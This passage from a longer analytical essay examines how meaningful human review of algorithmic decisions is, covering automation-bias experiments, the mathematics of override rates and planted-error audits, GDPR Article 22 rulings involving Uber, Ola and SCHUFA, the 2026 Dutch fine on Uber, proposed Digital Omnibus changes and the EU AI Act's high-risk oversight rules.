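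Those workers could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that, in the same county, the software alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of black and white children whose cases went on to investigation. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. This shows that experienced staff were doing more than approving the score, though it does not prove that each changed decision was right.

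In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better.

People can therefore catch a machine's errors, particularly if they know the work and have information the software lacks. Green is right that a legal requirement for "a human" does not guarantee a reviewer who has that knowledge and information or who catches errors. His demand for evidence before adoption still holds despite the counterexamples, because an agency would have to measure its reviewers' performance to know whether they resemble the Allegheny staff or the 90% of judges.

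### What improves review

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer is the change with the clearest experimental support. Green and Chen tested this in their second study, measuring how far each format moved people from their unaided performance (0) towards that of the machine's score (1). In the bail task, people reached 0.46 when they saw the score from the start and 0.60 when they made their own estimate first. In the loan task, the figures were 0.68 and 0.82.

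Judging first also reduced racial differences in how people used the score. When the score exceeded people's own estimates, the gap in its influence on predictions about black and white defendants fell from 0.38 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means complete reliance. But people who judged first were still less accurate than the score and no better at recognising when it was wrong.

The method gives the organisation a record of the machine's influence on each reviewer. Green and Chen calculate this influence by dividing how far the reviewer moved towards the machine's score by the gap between that score and the reviewer's first estimate. Someone who first puts a risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 50% has moved 30 points out of a possible 40, an influence of 0.75. If a reviewer's figure is close to 1 on nearly every case, the first judgement has little effect.

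Showing advice less often can help too. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested software that offered its risk estimate only when the estimate was expected to be more accurate than the person's. People made better predictions with this selective advice than when they always received it.

Feedback is harder to get right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted to know how their decisions turned out, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. But when Green and Chen told people the outcome after every prediction, accuracy fell. Many participants began to predict a risk of 0% or 100%, as though one defendant's outcome showed that risk was all or nothing. A monthly summary of many cases might avoid that mistake, but their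 experiment did not test one.

Reviewers also need enough time to read what they are approving. An organisation can time experienced staff on a sample of complete files and investigate anyone who works much faster. This would expose 1.2-second reviews, but not a reviewer who reads every page and then defers to the score.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

Many organisations record how often reviewers change the machine's decision. A rate near zero could mean that reviewers approve decisions without checking them, or that they check carefully and the machine is almost always right.

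Let m be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, k the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and s the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. For yes-or-no decisions:

**Override rate = mk + (1 − m)s**

The second part cannot be less than zero, so the catch rate, k, can be no higher than the override rate divided by m. If reviewers change 0.5% of decisions, the most they can be catching is:

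| Machine's error rate | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% |

The same override rate is consistent with perfect review in the first row, but in the last row it means reviewers missed nearly all of the machine's errors. The rate is a warning only if the organisation knows that the machine is wrong more often than reviewers override it.

A high override rate does not prove that reviewers improve decisions. If a machine is wrong on 5% of cases, reviewers might catch 60% of its errors but wrongly change 4% of its correct decisions. Out of 1,000 cases, they would correct 30 errors and introduce 38, raising the error rate from 5% to 5.8%, even though their override rate of 6.8% would look healthy in a management report.

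To find m, the organisation can ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answers. Waiting for outcomes gives a one-sided picture. Lenders and judges see their mistakes only when they have been lenient, according to an article from the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. A borrower who defaults appears in the records, but nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Scoring reviewers on visible mistakes therefore gives them a reason to become harsher.

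An organisation can measure k directly by planting errors. It mixes cases in which the machine's answer is known to be wrong into the ordinary work, without telling reviewers which they are, and removes them before anyone acts on the result. Airport security has long done something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. About 60 planted errors are enough to measure a catch rate near 80% to within ten percentage points. The organisation can measure s in the same way by planting cases in which the machine is right.

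Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) addresses this problem in software security, where one AI model may check another's code, but the mathematics also applies to human reviewers. If some cases are hard for both the machine and the reviewer, their mistakes coincide, and more errors get through than their separate error rates would suggest.

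In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 refund claims, 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard. The machine is wrong on 2% of the easy claims and 32% of the hard ones, or 5% overall. Reviewers miss 10% of errors in easy claims and 60% in hard ones, so they would miss 15% of errors planted evenly across all the claims. After review, 18 of the machine's errors remain among the easy claims and 192 among the hard ones, a total of 210. A manager who multiplied the 5% error rate by the 15% miss rate would expect only 75.

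Ghanem's measure is the actual figure divided by the expected one, here 2.8. A result of 1 would mean that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the machine's. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's decision before forming a view is no longer independent, which is another reason to have reviewers judge first. To calculate the ratio, an organisation needs to know which of the machine's errors got past its reviewers, so it still has to re-examine some approved cases.

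All these measures require an agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that there may not be one for fairness in hiring, where the company that built the system and the employer that uses it may define fairness differently. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but proving that a reviewer deferred too much to the system would be difficult if nobody agreed on what the reviewer should have decided.

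Where the right answer is clear, the results should help determine which cases to review. The earlier refund example assumed that reviewers use their own judgement and err on 3% of claims, so a €4 review was worth its cost only if the machine had more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If reviewers instead copy the machine on half of the claims, whether or not it is right, each review does half as much good and the threshold rises to 7%. If they copy it on 90% of claims, the threshold rises to 23%.

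## 2021 to 2026: courts and regulators apply Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, but it does not specify how an organisation proves that a person took part. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought that question to the Dutch courts.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but they sued in Amsterdam because the companies that controlled their data were based there. The Amsterdam District Court decided three cases on 11 March 2021.

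In one case, Uber accused four drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts. The drivers argued that Uber's software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that the software only flagged suspicious activity, which a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two employees on the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The court accepted this explanation, which the drivers had little means of contradicting, and ruled that the decisions were not solely automated. The software had also temporarily blocked a driver without human involvement, but the court thought this had no lasting effect and so fell outside Article 22.

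Ola lost on one point, the deductions its software made from drivers' earnings for rides it classed as invalid. No employee took part in these deductions, and the court treated each one as a solely automated decision with a significant effect. It ordered Ola to tell the drivers the main criteria for the deductions and the role those criteria played.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a much stricter view of Uber's risk team. Uber had described a procedure but had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, or that they did more than accept what the software flagged as suspicious. The court concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic and that Article 22 applied.

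The two courts differed mainly in how much proof they expected from Uber. The appeal court's approach is better because a driver cannot know what happened in Uber's office, whereas Uber can produce the case file, the time each employee spent on it and the number of accusations they rejected. A company that really investigates its drivers should be able to supply this evidence easily.

Uber's two-person rule also offers less protection than it appears to. Suppose each employee, working alone, would notice 60% of wrong accusations, and both must agree before an account closes. If they judge independently, both miss 16% of wrong accusations (0.4 × 0.4). If the second employee copies the first, both miss 40%. A court that hears only that two people approved a decision cannot tell which figure is closer to the actual rate.

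The Court of Appeal also found that the systems for allocating rides and calculating fares made decisions that significantly affected drivers. The software determines how much a driver can earn over a week, even if losing a single ride hardly matters. The court ordered the companies to disclose more about how these systems worked and rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified giving dismissed drivers no explanation. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not fully complied in two drivers' cases and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

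### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

Uber both ran the software and employed the risk team. But in lending, one company often calculates a score and another decides whether to grant the loan, so each can say the other is responsible. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to explain the score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no further action against the agency, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU Court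 of Justice.

The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case, so the score effectively determined the outcome even if a bank clerk sent the refusal.

The Court gave a practical reason for reading "decision" this broadly. If only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could not effectively use her right to an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know the method.

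The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions to calculate scores that lenders relied on this heavily. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", so the phrase is open to interpretation. A lender that rejects everyone below a cut-off clearly draws strongly on the score, but one that also weighs income, savings and a conversation with the applicant may not. Because lenders can use the same score in different ways, an agency cannot be sure whether its own calculation is a decision without finding out how its customers use the score.

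### Applying SCHUFA to a generative model

The Court ruled on a credit score and not on a language model, so applying its reasoning to one is an inference. Suppose an employer uses a generative model to read 1,000 job applications and recommend whom to interview. A recruiter makes the final choice in every case, with these results:

| Model's recommendation | Applications | Recruiter disagrees | Override rate |
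|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Reject | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 | 6.7% |

The overall override rate suggests that the recruiter is exercising some judgement. But the recruiter rejects 99% of the applicants the model recommends rejecting. This closely resembles SCHUFA, where a bad score nearly always meant no loan, even though a good one did not guarantee approval. The model's recommendation to reject therefore probably counts as the decision, and the employer would need an exception under Article 22 to use it this way. The employer would also have to tell applicants about the automation and let them appeal to a person.

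The inference is weaker when one employer both runs the model and rejects the applicant, because part of the Court's reasoning depended on different organisations doing these two things. The employer would probably still face the Amsterdam appeal court's test, which is based directly on what the reviewer did.

A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that a recruiter relies on the model, since both may be right. Having recruiters judge before seeing the model's recommendation, as in Green and Chen's experiments, would give the employer legal evidence that they judged independently. An employer that records only the final outcome would have trouble showing that its recruiter did more than accept the model's recommendations.

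A supplier that rates job candidates by its own criteria and sells the ratings to many employers resembles SCHUFA, and might have to comply with Article 22 itself. If it instead runs a model on an employer's instructions, it normally processes the data on the employer's behalf, and the main responsibility stays with the employer.

### What an applicant can learn about the logic

On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice addressed whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of their own case or only to a general description of the system, a question that had divided scholars since 2016. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, which would not adequately explain how it had reached the result.

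The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of both how the automated process works and the result it produced. The company must describe the procedure and principles it applied to the person's data in a form the person can understand. Providing an algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed list of every step would not be enough.

This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued for, and it goes further than the regulators' 2018 guidelines.

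The Court suggested that one way to explain a decision is to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the Finnish credit case, Svea Ekonomi could have told the applicant that he would have qualified for credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. This would have been more informative than the whole table of points, and it would have given him the grounds for his discrimination case.

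But a company could choose which changes to mention. Many rejected applicants would pass with a higher income, a longer payment history or a different postcode. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that another €200 of monthly income would have been enough, without disclosing that the application would also have passed if the applicant had been of the opposite sex. An explanation of this kind is useful for contesting a decision only if it covers all the factors that made a large difference, including any that would embarrass the company.

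Austrian law generally let a company refuse an access request if answering it would endanger trade secrets. The Court ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. This review could take a long time, which is a particular drawback when the dispute is over a small purchase such as a phone.

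Two German data protection authorities have fined companies for inadequately explaining automated credit card refusals. In May 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000. The bank's software had rejected a customer with a good credit score and a regular high income, and when he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about scoring. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain refusals properly to customers who also had good credit records. Their good records gave these applicants reason to suspect a mistake, but someone with a mediocre record is less likely to ask for an explanation.

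### The €825 million fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

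The case against Uber concerned events between 2018 and 2022. It began when 171 drivers in France complained to the French regulator, CNIL, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had broken the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about the automation, but had since stopped both violations.

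The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, stated the main objection: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Article 22 doesn't always require human review before a decision, since two of its exceptions let a company offer it afterwards, but the authority had found that Uber breached the prohibition itself.

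The finding on temporary deactivation departs from the District Court's 2021 ruling, which dismissed a temporary block as too minor. The regulator considered the income drivers lost while they could not work, which is surely more realistic for someone who pays for a car and rent out of each week's fares.

European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for violations of this kind. The Dutch authority put Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum fine was about €1.78 billion. The actual fine of €825 million was roughly 1.85% of turnover. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, ranks it as the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States. Italy's regulator had fined the food delivery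 company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024 in cases that included automated management of its riders.

The €825 million fine does not compensate the drivers, who would have to claim damages separately. The authority has not published how many drivers lost their accounts or how many of the deactivations were mistaken, so the fine does not show how accurate the software was. Under Article 22, Uber would have needed an exception to let software alone act on a suspicion, even if every suspicion had been correct.

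Uber told Reuters, "We strongly disagree with this decision and disproportionate fine." It added that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. Uber has appealed, and the courts have not yet given a final decision.

The appeal will test the legal basis and the size of the fine, but it may not add much on what makes human review meaningful. Unlike the Amsterdam appeal court, which had to assess the role employees played in a decision, the regulator found decisions in which no employee took part. The fine came about four years after the conduct ended, so any driver who lost income in 2018 had waited eight years for the ruling.

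### Can automation be "necessary" if a person could decide?

While the regulator was working on the Uber case, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. The part of the package that amends the AI Act is already law, but the changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

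The dispute is about Article 22's exception for contracts, which permits a solely automated decision if "the decision" is necessary for a contract. This could mean either that some decision must be necessary or that automating it must be. A loan always meets the first test, because the lender has to decide whether to grant it before signing a contract, but it rarely meets the second, because a loan officer could make the decision instead. The regulators' guidelines adopt the second reading. Under them, the exception doesn't apply if a less intrusive method is available, and that method may be a human decision.

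The Commission's draft adopted the first view. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the draft wording, under which the contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". An explanatory recital added that when several equally effective automated methods exist, the organisation should use the least intrusive. The organisation would therefore compare automated methods only with each other, not with a decision made by a human.

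In the earlier example, one employer receives 60 job applications and another receives 20,000. At ten minutes each, a recruiter would need ten hours to read the first set and more than 3,300 hours to read the second. The guidelines support automated rejection only for the second employer. Under the Commission's text, both employers could let software reject applicants without human review, because a person's ability to read the 60 applications would no longer count against the first employer.

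The change could also have helped Uber, though this is an inference, since the regulator's full reasoning on the exceptions may rest on other points. Uber could argue that it has to suspend suspected fraudsters to carry out its contracts with drivers. The human review it now provides suggests that people could have made the decisions all along, but under the Commission's wording that would be irrelevant. The change would not have excused Uber's failure to inform its drivers, and they could still have demanded a human review after losing their accounts.

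Companies have good reason to want a clearer rule. People assessed loans and job applications long before computers did, so if the possibility of a human decision ruled out the exception, almost nobody could use it, which is presumably not what the GDPR's drafters intended. The guidelines avoid this result by accepting that human review may be impractical when the number of cases is very large, but they don't specify how large. A lender with 500 applications a day can't be confident that the exception applies until a regulator investigates.

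Critics argue that the Commission's wording solves this problem by removing most of the test. Nearly all loans, jobs, insurance policies and platform work involve a contract. If an organisation only has to show that it needed to make some decision about the contract, it may let software make that decision in most of the situations Article 22 was written for. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the change would greatly expand organisations' discretion. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban.

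EDRi also objects that the Commission's version, which would permit solely automated decisions "only where" one of three exceptions applies, replaces a prohibition with a conditional permission. This objection is weaker than the one about the necessity clause, which is the more harmful change. A rule that permits something only in three situations still forbids it in all others. The GDPR's drafters had dropped the words "only if" from an earlier version, so restoring similar words could even make the prohibition plainer.

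As a compromise, the law could keep the human alternative in the comparison but let an organisation automate a decision if it shows that prior human review would cause serious delay or cost relative to what is at stake for the person. An instant decision on a €50 purchase would easily meet this test. A decision to permanently end someone's access to work usually would not, since a day's delay for review harms the company little compared with what the worker could lose. The formula for review thresholds makes the same comparison, provided the loss it uses includes the worker's.

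### The Council's drafts and Parliament's delay

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the Commission's proposal. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities published a joint opinion opposing the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. The definition matters for automated decisions because Article 22 protects only people whose personal data an organisation processes. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who wanted any changes to the GDPR to clarify obligations while keeping a high level of protection.

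The Council's first draft followed the same month. EDRi welcomed it in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the draft appeared to drop both the change to the structure of Article 22 and the new definition of personal data.

The argument about necessity continued. In May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its recital still said that an organisation may automate a contractual decision even if a person could also make it. Moving that point from the article to a recital would weaken it, because judges would still have to decide what "necessary" means in the article.

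In June, the Council's presidency argued in *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) that simplification should not substantively revise the GDPR's core principles. It listed 17 ways its draft would simplify the GDPR and the rules on cookies, none of which concerned automated decisions.

Some business groups thought the Council was retreating too far from simplification. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, called the retreat a step in the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. Marketing companies also urged the Council not to rush, and FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) warned against putting speed ahead of competitiveness. More than 30 business associations appealed for a delay, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. At the end of June, a group of governments led by Germany asked for more time, and the Council took the item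 off its agenda.

Ambassadors discussed a new compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 179-page text. White's summary of the mandate's GDPR changes covers sensitive data, biometric checks and AI training, but mentions no changes to the rules on automated decisions. If the mandate keeps the May recital, the Council would leave the wording of Article 22 largely unchanged but encourage courts to read the contract exception more broadly.

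Parliament has not adopted a position. Two of its committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. The draft largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that, so the present Article 22 continues to apply.

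The Commission's proposal would also let organisations charge for or refuse an access request if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect whether people discover automated decisions. Uber and Ola made a similar argument in Amsterdam against drivers who wanted their data partly to clarify their employment position and gather evidence, but the District Court rejected it in 2021. The Council's February draft would instead require the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention, a much harder test.

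A worker who requests data to challenge a dismissal has a legitimate reason even if privacy is not the main concern. Without their access requests, the Amsterdam drivers would have had much less evidence to put before a judge. A European Trade Union Institute study found that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights, according to Turki (2026) on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page.

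### Recruitment in 2027

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen automated recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. In these yearly actions, participating national authorities examine the same subject at the same time. They may send organisations a questionnaire or open formal investigations, and the Board then compares the results. For the 2024 action, on the right of access to personal data, 30 authorities gathered answers from 1,185 organisations.

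Recruitment is a good choice because complaints are unlikely to reveal its faults. Uber's drivers knew at once that they had lost their accounts, and 171 of them were able to organise. A rejected job applicant usually receives a short email and cannot tell whether anyone read the application. Applicants to the same employer rarely know one another, so they cannot compare results, and many would hesitate to complain about a company they may want to apply to again.

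Regulators could ask each employer how many rejected applications a recruiter opened, how long the recruiter spent on them, and how often the recruiter disagreed with a recommendation to reject. They could then check the answers against the employer's logs for a sample of rejected applications. They would learn less by asking only whether a person makes the final decision, because many employers would give reassuring answers.

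## 2021 to 2028: what the EU AI Act requires of high-risk decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when no person took a meaningful part in a decision. The obligations in the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, depend instead on what the software is for. The Act works much like product safety law. The provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed, and then supplies it, must ensure that it meets certain requirements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must use it properly. A bank that builds its own loan software is both provider and deployer.

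The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists as needing special controls. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for most decisions about people, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

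### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 makes a system high-risk in two ways. One covers products and their safety components. The other covers the uses in Annex III, and most decisions about people come under it. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* has eight areas and includes systems intended for:

- filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and deciding on promotion or dismissal
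- deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and reducing, stopping or reclaiming them
- assessing a person's creditworthiness, except systems used to detect financial fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance
- examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.

Within the eight areas, only the listed uses count as high-risk. One area includes "essential private services", but a company can use AI to make serious decisions about such services without coming under the Act's high-risk rules. For example, the Commission's AI Act Service Desk says the list does not cover software that decides whether a health insurance claim is valid. A European insurer could therefore run claims software like Cigna's without any high-risk duties.

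The software must also be an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt's division by 26 would fall outside the Act, and the Michigan agency's matching rules probably would too. Knight Capital's share trading is not among the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Of those four failures, the high-risk rules would clearly cover only the Dutch one, because the benefits office used a model trained on earlier applications.

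In one Service Desk example, which closely resembles the Dutch case, software flags benefit applications for possible fraud and a case handler then investigates. The Service Desk counts this software as high-risk because a flag can lead to benefits being delayed, suspended or refused. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state the general rule that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". If AI filters job applications, the employer is using a high-risk system even if a recruiter makes every final choice.

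A provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts. Under the guidelines, the parts count as a single system if together they influence a listed decision.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, by an Irish law firm, summarises the conditions. The system must do at least one of the following:

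- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect unusual patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

In the Service Desk's examples, a chatbot that tells a benefits officer an applicant's age can qualify for the exemption, but one that advises the officer on how the law applies to that applicant cannot, because the advice influences the decision. Software that translates applications can also qualify, as can software that summarises medical reports if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

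The last example understates how much a summary can affect a decision. A case handler with 40 files a day may read only the summaries, and a summary that leaves out a diagnosis could then lead to a refusal. But the exemption depends on the provider's intended use, so the provider could still describe the task as minor.

A listed system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption and is always high-risk, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated evaluation of a person.

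The exemption is meant for tasks that hardly affect a decision, but evaluating an applicant is part of the decision. Software that sorts loan applications by arrival date performs a narrow task. If it sorts them by how reliable each applicant seems, the loan officer has an opinion of the applicant before opening the file, as the Dutch benefits officials did. Most scoring systems profile people, so their providers cannot use the exemption.

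Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasons before putting the system on the market, and national authorities can ask to see them. Providers must also register the system in an EU database. The amendment kept the registration but shortened the entry.

### What the provider must build

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and test its accuracy. Article 14 adds that people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

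- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In 2012, Knight Capital's technicians had no procedure for stopping their trading system in a safe state. For a loan system, a safe state might mean holding new applications for staff, but refusing every applicant while the system is off would not be safe.

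The provider can build these measures into the software, tell the deployer to carry them out, or do both. The method with the best experimental support is to have reviewers record a first judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. A provider might design a screen that hides the recommendation until then, or tell the deployer to have reviewers work in that order.

Article 14 requires that someone be able to intervene in a high-risk system, but not that a person approve every decision. The amount of oversight can vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Depending on the risks, it might be enough for a bank to let software refuse loans while a trained employee watches the pattern of refusals, examines a sample and has the power to stop the system. The article requires a check of each case only for software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their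 faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

A bank that relies on this lighter kind of oversight still makes solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, because nobody reviews most of the cases. The bank could therefore comply with Article 14 of the AI Act but violate Article 22 with the same loan system.

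### What the deployer must do

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The deployer must also monitor the system, stop using it if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

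Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people. This would help rejected job applicants who cannot tell whether anyone read their applications. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law requires something different. The Finnish loan applicant waited about 32 months for a ruling, so an employer that kept logs for only six months might delete them long before a similar case ended. Banks keep the logs with their other regulatory records. They can also meet the monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance. This avoids duplicate work, but those rules exist largely to keep banks sound and may cover unfair treatment of applicants less thoroughly.

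A deployer can become a provider without building anything from scratch. For example, a bank that uses a general office assistant to assess borrowers takes on the provider's duties. The amendment requires the original supplier to help with documents and technical access, unless the supplier clearly ruled out high-risk use.

Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system. Article 27, which appears in its amended form in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The assessment must cover who may be affected, what harm they may suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer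 must send the results to the authorities.

Under the amendment, a deployer can reuse relevant parts of its GDPR impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire. This seems sensible if the deployer reconsiders the risks, but it also makes copying easier. Most private employers have no duty under Article 27, although recruitment software is high-risk.

The amendment also lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias if no other method would be effective and they take strict precautions. A bank could use this data to test whether its software refuses more applicants from one ethnic group, but the new provision does not require it to.

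### A right to an explanation, even when a person decided

Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), a person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers nearly all systems in Annex III, but applies only when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

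The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2025. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not provide this right, so its main use is for decisions in which a person took part. A job applicant could use it, for example, if a recruiter relied on an AI ranking to reject them. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because it closely resembles the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, wants explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively, which is much the same test the Court applied to the GDPR.

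Read literally, Article 86 may not entitle applicants to an explanation from either the lender or the credit agency when the lender buys in credit scores. The Service Desk says that the agency's scoring system is high-risk even if another company uses the scores to decide. But Article 86 covers decisions "taken by the deployer", and the agency may be the deployer while the lender makes the decision. The SCHUFA ruling closes this gap when the lender draws strongly on the score, because the GDPR then treats the score itself as the decision. The ruling may not help when the score is only one factor among several.

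It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The amendment did not change that date, but it did postpone the parts of Article 6 that make a system high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody has a right to an explanation under the Act before then. An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed other provisions by name but not this one. The bank probably has the stronger argument, but no court has ruled on the question.

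### One bank, three decisions

Suppose in 2028 a bank uses new AI software to refuse a customer a personal loan, close their account for suspected fraud, and decline to refund a €30 fee.

| Decision | AI Act's high-risk rules | GDPR Article 22 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | Apply | Applies if no person meaningfully reviewed it | A person need not approve the refusal beforehand |
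| Close the account | Probably do not apply | Applies if no person meaningfully reviewed it | If a person did review it, neither set of rules applies |
| Keep the fee | Do not apply | Probably does not apply | No special right to a review or an explanation |

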